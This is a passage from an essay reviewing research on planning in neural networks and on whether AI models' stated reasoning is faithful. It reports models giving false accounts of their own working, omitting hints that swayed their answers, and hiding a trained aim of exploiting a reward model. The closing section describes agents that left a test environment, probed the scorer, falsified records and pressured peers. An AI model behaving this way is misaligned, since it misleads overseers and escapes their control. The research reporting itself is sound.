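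Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's own square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The team also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in that component to zero was enough to lower a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less. A probe identified where the third move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy.

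These experiments covered only difficult puzzles and one line of play in each, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

### A route for every box

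In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without any component designed to predict what its actions would do. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

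The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When these predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they formed routes from the boxes to the targets before the agent had moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

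The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned, and counted how often it solved the level by the long route. The table shows the results for each of the network's three layers.

| What the researchers altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
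|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own planned route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same places, with random changes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The planned route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same places, with random changes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples where it switched from a poor plan to a better one. Even so, the agent seems closer to the rat that works out where each door leads than to the one that stores a value for each door, although its designers never gave it a model of the game. Training on varied tasks apparently produced a planner here, as Hubinger's team had argued it might.

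### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the last word before writing the line that leads to it. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could instead have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's calculations. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a particular word or rhyme.

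The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Earlier words in the line also changed, so that a line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". If the change had merely made the model more likely to say "rabbit" at some point, the model would not have prepared for the word so well.

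The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful cases they published are good evidence that a language model can plan ahead, but they don't show how often it does. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since.

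In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested how three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, write rhyming couplets, using more than ten model sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. Probes alone might have suggested that all three families plan. The sound that ends the first line already predicts the rhyme, so a model could carry the information at the line break without using it until the end of the next line.

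### Arithmetic by many small rules

Planning is a fairly general procedure, but Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Each important unit, or neuron, responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the probability of some answers. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and favours numbers in that range.

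A simplified example shows how such rules can combine to answer 226 − 68. One rule favours answers from 150 to 180. Another favours even answers because both numbers are even. A third favours answers ending in 8, because subtracting a number ending in 8 from a larger one ending in 6 always gives an answer ending in 8. A fourth favours answers near 155 because the numbers are close to 225 and 70. The answer 158 is chosen because all four rules favour it, while only three favour 168. None of the rules could solve the problem alone, and they need not operate in any particular order.

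Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B as following rules of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced average accuracy on the problems it applied to from about 95% to 66%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The neurons therefore help to produce the answers.

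However, these models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily use the school method of working digit by digit. Models that receive each digit separately might learn something else. The researchers also looked for patterns that people find easy to recognise, so they could have missed a more general method behind them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a slightly more organised way. Lindsey and colleagues found that one route through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a remembered fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95. This resembles the shortcut of estimating the total and working out the last digit exactly, but when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the method taught in school.

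The model also uses the remembered fact outside explicit sums. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year of a journal's 36th volume, given that the first appeared in 1960, and when it reads a table of astronomical measurements in which an interval of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature in the journal example with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

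Finding simple rules inside a system doesn't show that it doesn't reason. The school method of addition relies on remembered sums, but the way a child applies them makes it general, even without insight at each step. Similarly, every planner has parts that don't plan. To tell whether a system has a general method, researchers have to examine how its parts work together as well as what each one does.

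### Orbits without gravitation

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force, equal to

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and a planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that they account for) above 0.9999.

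They then trained the network a little further on examples of the forces. If it had learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described these predictions, and the program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on one of the masses but not on the distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions.

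Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training rewarded.

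These experiments test how a network learns something new, not what its activations contain. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the orbit network itself and traced much of the failure to its design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and used a separate symbol for each, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

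Liu's team gave new networks the actual coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network that could see a long record of past positions fitted ellipses to them, as Kepler did. One that could see only the most recent positions developed internal representations of the force. This makes sense because, over a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

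so someone who knows the force needs only the last two positions.

Both networks can score well in training, but they should behave differently if a collision knocks a planet off course. The network with a short memory can follow the new path almost at once, while the other would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before and after the collision. Whether a system learns a general law therefore depends partly on which solution its design makes easier to learn.

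### What a versatile agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action will lead from one state to another. By that definition, a system that can predict what happens next has a world model, even if it doesn't know a law like Newton's.

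The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The probabilities never change, and the agent always has at least two actions available.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its policy settles on one action for each history and goal.
- Its goals can be chains of up to n steps, or a choice between such chains, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

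An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then work out every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an action has the expected result half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent is only half as successful as it could be (δ = 0.5). If the agent can manage goals with 101 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points. If it can manage 10,001 steps, the error is at most 1 point. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

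The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and checking which half it pursues. For example, a lever might open a door only some of the time. The agent presses either a red or a blue button, then pulls the lever 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If it presses blue for every k up to 29 and red from 30 onwards, the lever must open the door about 30% of the time. A less capable agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. The method is like inferring how likely someone thinks a horse is to win from the bets she will accept.

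The theorem implies little about narrow agents. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly. Given two levers, such an agent pulls the one more likely to open the door, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. An agent that only runs to the right-hand end of a level needn't contain much of a model either. Even versatile agents may know little about very rare events. Real agents also seldom see everything around them, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

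More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish how the agent uses its model, or whether it uses one at all. It shows that the policy contains the information, since an observer can extract it by checking which actions the policy picks for enough goals. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would pass this test, just as Block's machine could hold a sensible conversation. Practical agents have no room for such a table, so the theorem makes it more likely that they have an internal model. But to learn whether a model guides a particular choice, researchers still have to find the model and change it.

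### A winning move that the network did not play

One system can combine planning and heuristics, and both may contribute to the same output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route inside it goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes favour the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which mattered more. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore outweighed the shortcut, at least when the researchers intervened.

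In Leela, heuristics sometimes override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner's team had found was still working, and disrupting it made the correct move even less likely. Yet the network's final choice was usually a quieter move, and 87% of the solutions it rejected involved a sacrifice.

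Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the failures. When they steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference is therefore a cause of the failures, though the researchers don't know exactly how the network implements it.

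Besides choosing moves, the network also estimates its chances of winning from a position. When the researchers gave it the positions after both moves, its estimate was higher for the correct move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. Choosing the quiet move was thus inconsistent with its own estimates, which makes the choice hard to defend as a preference for safety. The network resembles Boysen's chimpanzees, which could follow the rule about the sweets when they saw numerals but not when they saw food.

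The preference may still be a good one. Sacrifices usually lose in ordinary games, and puzzles are unusual because people select them for their surprising solutions. A network of this size might play best overall with a bias towards safety, and the bias could then be part of a bounded-optimal program. As with Aumann's rules, that would justify the program, but the move would still be a mistake.

Calling Leela rational or irrational as a whole therefore leaves out too much. It looks ahead in some positions and may not in others, and when it does, the result doesn't always determine its move. For a single decision, we can ask whether the system would have acted differently if it had computed different consequences. In the Sokoban levels with two routes, the answer was usually yes. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network had computed a winning continuation but played something else, so we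 can't count its move as a choice based on that calculation, even when the quiet move it played is good enough to win.

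## Do the reasons an AI states explain what it did?

Leela outputs only moves and estimates, so it cannot explain why it chose the quiet move. A language model will explain its choices fluently, but the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen were fluent too, so a fluent explanation may not give the real reasons. To judge the model's explanation, we first need to know whether it gave its reasons before or after it acted.

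A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can help produce the answer. An explanation that a user requests later can only describe how the model reached its answer. Either is unfaithful if it doesn't name what produced the answer. A later explanation may describe a process that never took place. A chain of thought can do this too, but it can also leave out something that influenced the answer, or continue long after the answer is fixed.

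### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, not the two routes it had used. The researchers checked whether it had used a different method in this longer conversation, and found the same features active as before.

Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters made its predictions more accurate, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. Most of the people whose explanations it imitated probably did carry the 1.

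The same model can write working that matches how it reached its answer on one problem but not on another. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers traced its answer to a real calculation of the square root of 64. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed. In another, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4, and the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. Its working showed the cosine first and then the multiplication, although the model had started from the product. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote working that led to those instead, but no suggestion changed its square root.

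### Planted hints

Researchers can seldom trace a calculation this closely. More often, they add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

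In the best-known experiment of this kind, recounted in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and code that seemed to grade the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

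Young tried the same six types of hint on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, did so in 89.9%, the highest. The best figures have therefore risen a great deal since DeepSeek-R1, but some newer models do no better. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged the hints better than its size did.

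We should treat small differences between these figures with caution, because Young found that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chance can also distort the figures. Suppose a model switches to C on 3% of questions without the professor's recommendation and on 15% with it. The recommendation then accounts for only four-fifths of the switches, and a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not give it as a reason for the rest.

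How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint and on which text the researcher reads. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports similar variation with how a cue reaches the model. In Young's own experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines this gap. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, but they may just leave it out, as a student leaves rough notes out of an essay. Either way, someone who reads only the answer won't learn about the hint. Many developers now publish only a summary of a model's chain of thought, which makes their newest models harder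 for outsiders to test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look at C again and find a good argument for it. If the model chose C because of that argument, its chain of thought gives the right reason and omits only what prompted the search. Similarly, a shopper who says she chose her stockings because they felt softest may be giving her real reason but omitting what drew her to that pair. An experimenter could test the model by having the professor recommend B instead. If the model then finds an equally confident argument for B, the professor's opinion is determining the answer and the model is finding arguments to fit it.

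Models can also give reasons that don't explain their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this with ordinary questions and compared it to motivated reasoning in people. For example, a model with an unstated bias towards "yes" might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the reverse when someone swaps the rivers in the question. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not always faithful.

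### When the model needs its working

These experiments mostly use hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. Harder problems may require written working, because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in succession before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start from that result when it produces the next token, much as a person can multiply larger numbers on paper than in her head. If a model can't reach the answer without its working, the working helps produce the answer.

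Experimenters test whether a model uses its written working by changing it. Suppose a model is asked to calculate 17 × 24 + 95, writes that 17 × 24 is 408, and then answers 503. The experimenter changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 513, it was using the written number. If it still answers 503, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. The experimenter can then delete the working, and if the model still answers 503, it did not need the working.

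Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, and the results vary greatly from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models could still answer correctly after researchers cut their reasoning short or added errors to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

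A model can pass this test even if its text leaves out something that influenced the answer. If an experimenter had changed the false cosine from 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably have multiplied by 5 and answered 3. The written number would have caused the answer, but the text would not reveal that the model had chosen the number to suit the user. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* distinguishes the two methods along these lines. Changing the hint while the reasoning stays much the same can show that something besides the text affects the answer, but only changing the text can show whether the text itself affects it.

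In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how models write about clues they must work out before using. It gave three models maths problems they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a model that now succeeded must have used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly. In another, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer is 4 more than the original length. METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs with clues too hard to solve that way, it found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

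That standard is lenient. A model could meet it by writing out the sums, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR counted only explicit admissions, the models did not reliably disclose that they had used a clue, even a hard one. However, another model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used one, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. Written reasoning can therefore show that a model used a clue even when the model does not admit it. But if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the flagged runs would be false alarms. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and newer models may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

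Training could also make a chain of thought less informative. If a developer rewarded reasoning that looked good, a model could learn to write such reasoning regardless of how it reached its answer. Anthropic (2025) says it avoids training on the chain of thought, most recently with Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those flaws, so it did not reveal this aim when asked. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey's team suppressed the features that represented the flaws, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%, so the aim it did not reveal was a cause of what it wrote.

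### Reporting an inner state

A conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting its inner state or making up something plausible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first appeared 2025) added the activations for a known concept to those of a running model and asked whether it noticed anything, so that he could check its answer against the concept he had added. Sometimes the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly, but according to VentureBeat this happened only about 20% of the time in the best conditions, and the models often added details that nobody could verify.

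A 20% detection rate is meaningful only if models claim to notice something less often when nothing has been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found a moderate rate of detection and no false alarms. Models detected injections best when writing in the assistant role they had learned in post-training, so most of the ability probably comes from that stage rather than from pre-training. Developers can also teach it directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model that learned to report injected concepts and then recognised "volcano", which was not in its training examples.

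Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that the models could notice an injection without reliably knowing what had been injected. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as apples.

To explain a choice, a model has to identify which of its states caused it. Correctly reporting an injected concept, such as "volcano", would not show that the model can do this. A more relevant test would inject a concept that changes the model's choice and then ask the model why it chose as it did.

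### How far the comparison with people goes

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum with a general theory of how people add, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people use general theories to explain their own choices. But people who confabulate are sincere, as the split-brain patient presumably was when he told his story about the shovel. Nobody has shown that Haiku believed anything about how it had added. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to call the story of the imaginary calculator "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for making something up without caring whether it is true.

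False explanations also affect people and models differently. In Cushman's theory, people come to believe the reasons they invent and use them elsewhere. A reason that a language model invents can influence the rest of the conversation, just as the husband's complaint about dinner limited what he could say later. But the model's parameters stay the same, so the reason doesn't affect the next conversation unless the developer trains the model on it or gives the model a record of it to read.

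Researchers also have a much better chance of detecting when a model's stated reasons don't explain its choice than they do with a person. They can restore the exact situation in which the model chose, delete the professor's opinion, and run it again a hundred times. They can't rerun a jealous husband's decision this way. They lose this advantage if they have only a record of what the model wrote and did.

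### A motive inferred from transcripts

METR faced this problem in August 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing had left their test environment. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

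The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agents often discussed the scorer, but the judgement about their reasons also rested on what they did. They had already found a way to produce the answers they were supposed to submit, and they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. An agent that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue, just as a rat that wants only pellets has no reason to search when it already has plenty.

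The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Their mistake makes the stated motive more credible, because the great effort they put into making their work look legitimate made sense only if they were acting on the false belief they had written down. The tasks were also very long, so the agents probably needed their written reasoning to carry them out. The messages need more careful reading, since agents used some to pressure others to take risks, and a message meant to persuade may not give the sender's own reasons.

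METR was careful about how much it claimed. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have made its reasoning look better than it was. They also ran on one of the two models involved in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A small part of the record was missing, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the researchers found were only small tests. OpenAI had also deactivated the model behind most of the agents, so the researchers couldn't change a line of its reasoning and see whether it would have acted differently.

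The judgement also describes the agents' joint project better than it describes each agent. According to METR, agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Similarly, someone may help dig a well because her friends are digging, even though the well is meant to provide water.

The investigation did not cover how the agents came to have these motives. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to investigate both the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Training that rewarded high scores might explain why the agents were so interested in the scorer, but it would not show that each of them wanted a high score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Many of these agents had little chance of passing anyway, but if they cared only about their own scores,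 they would still have gained nothing by helping.
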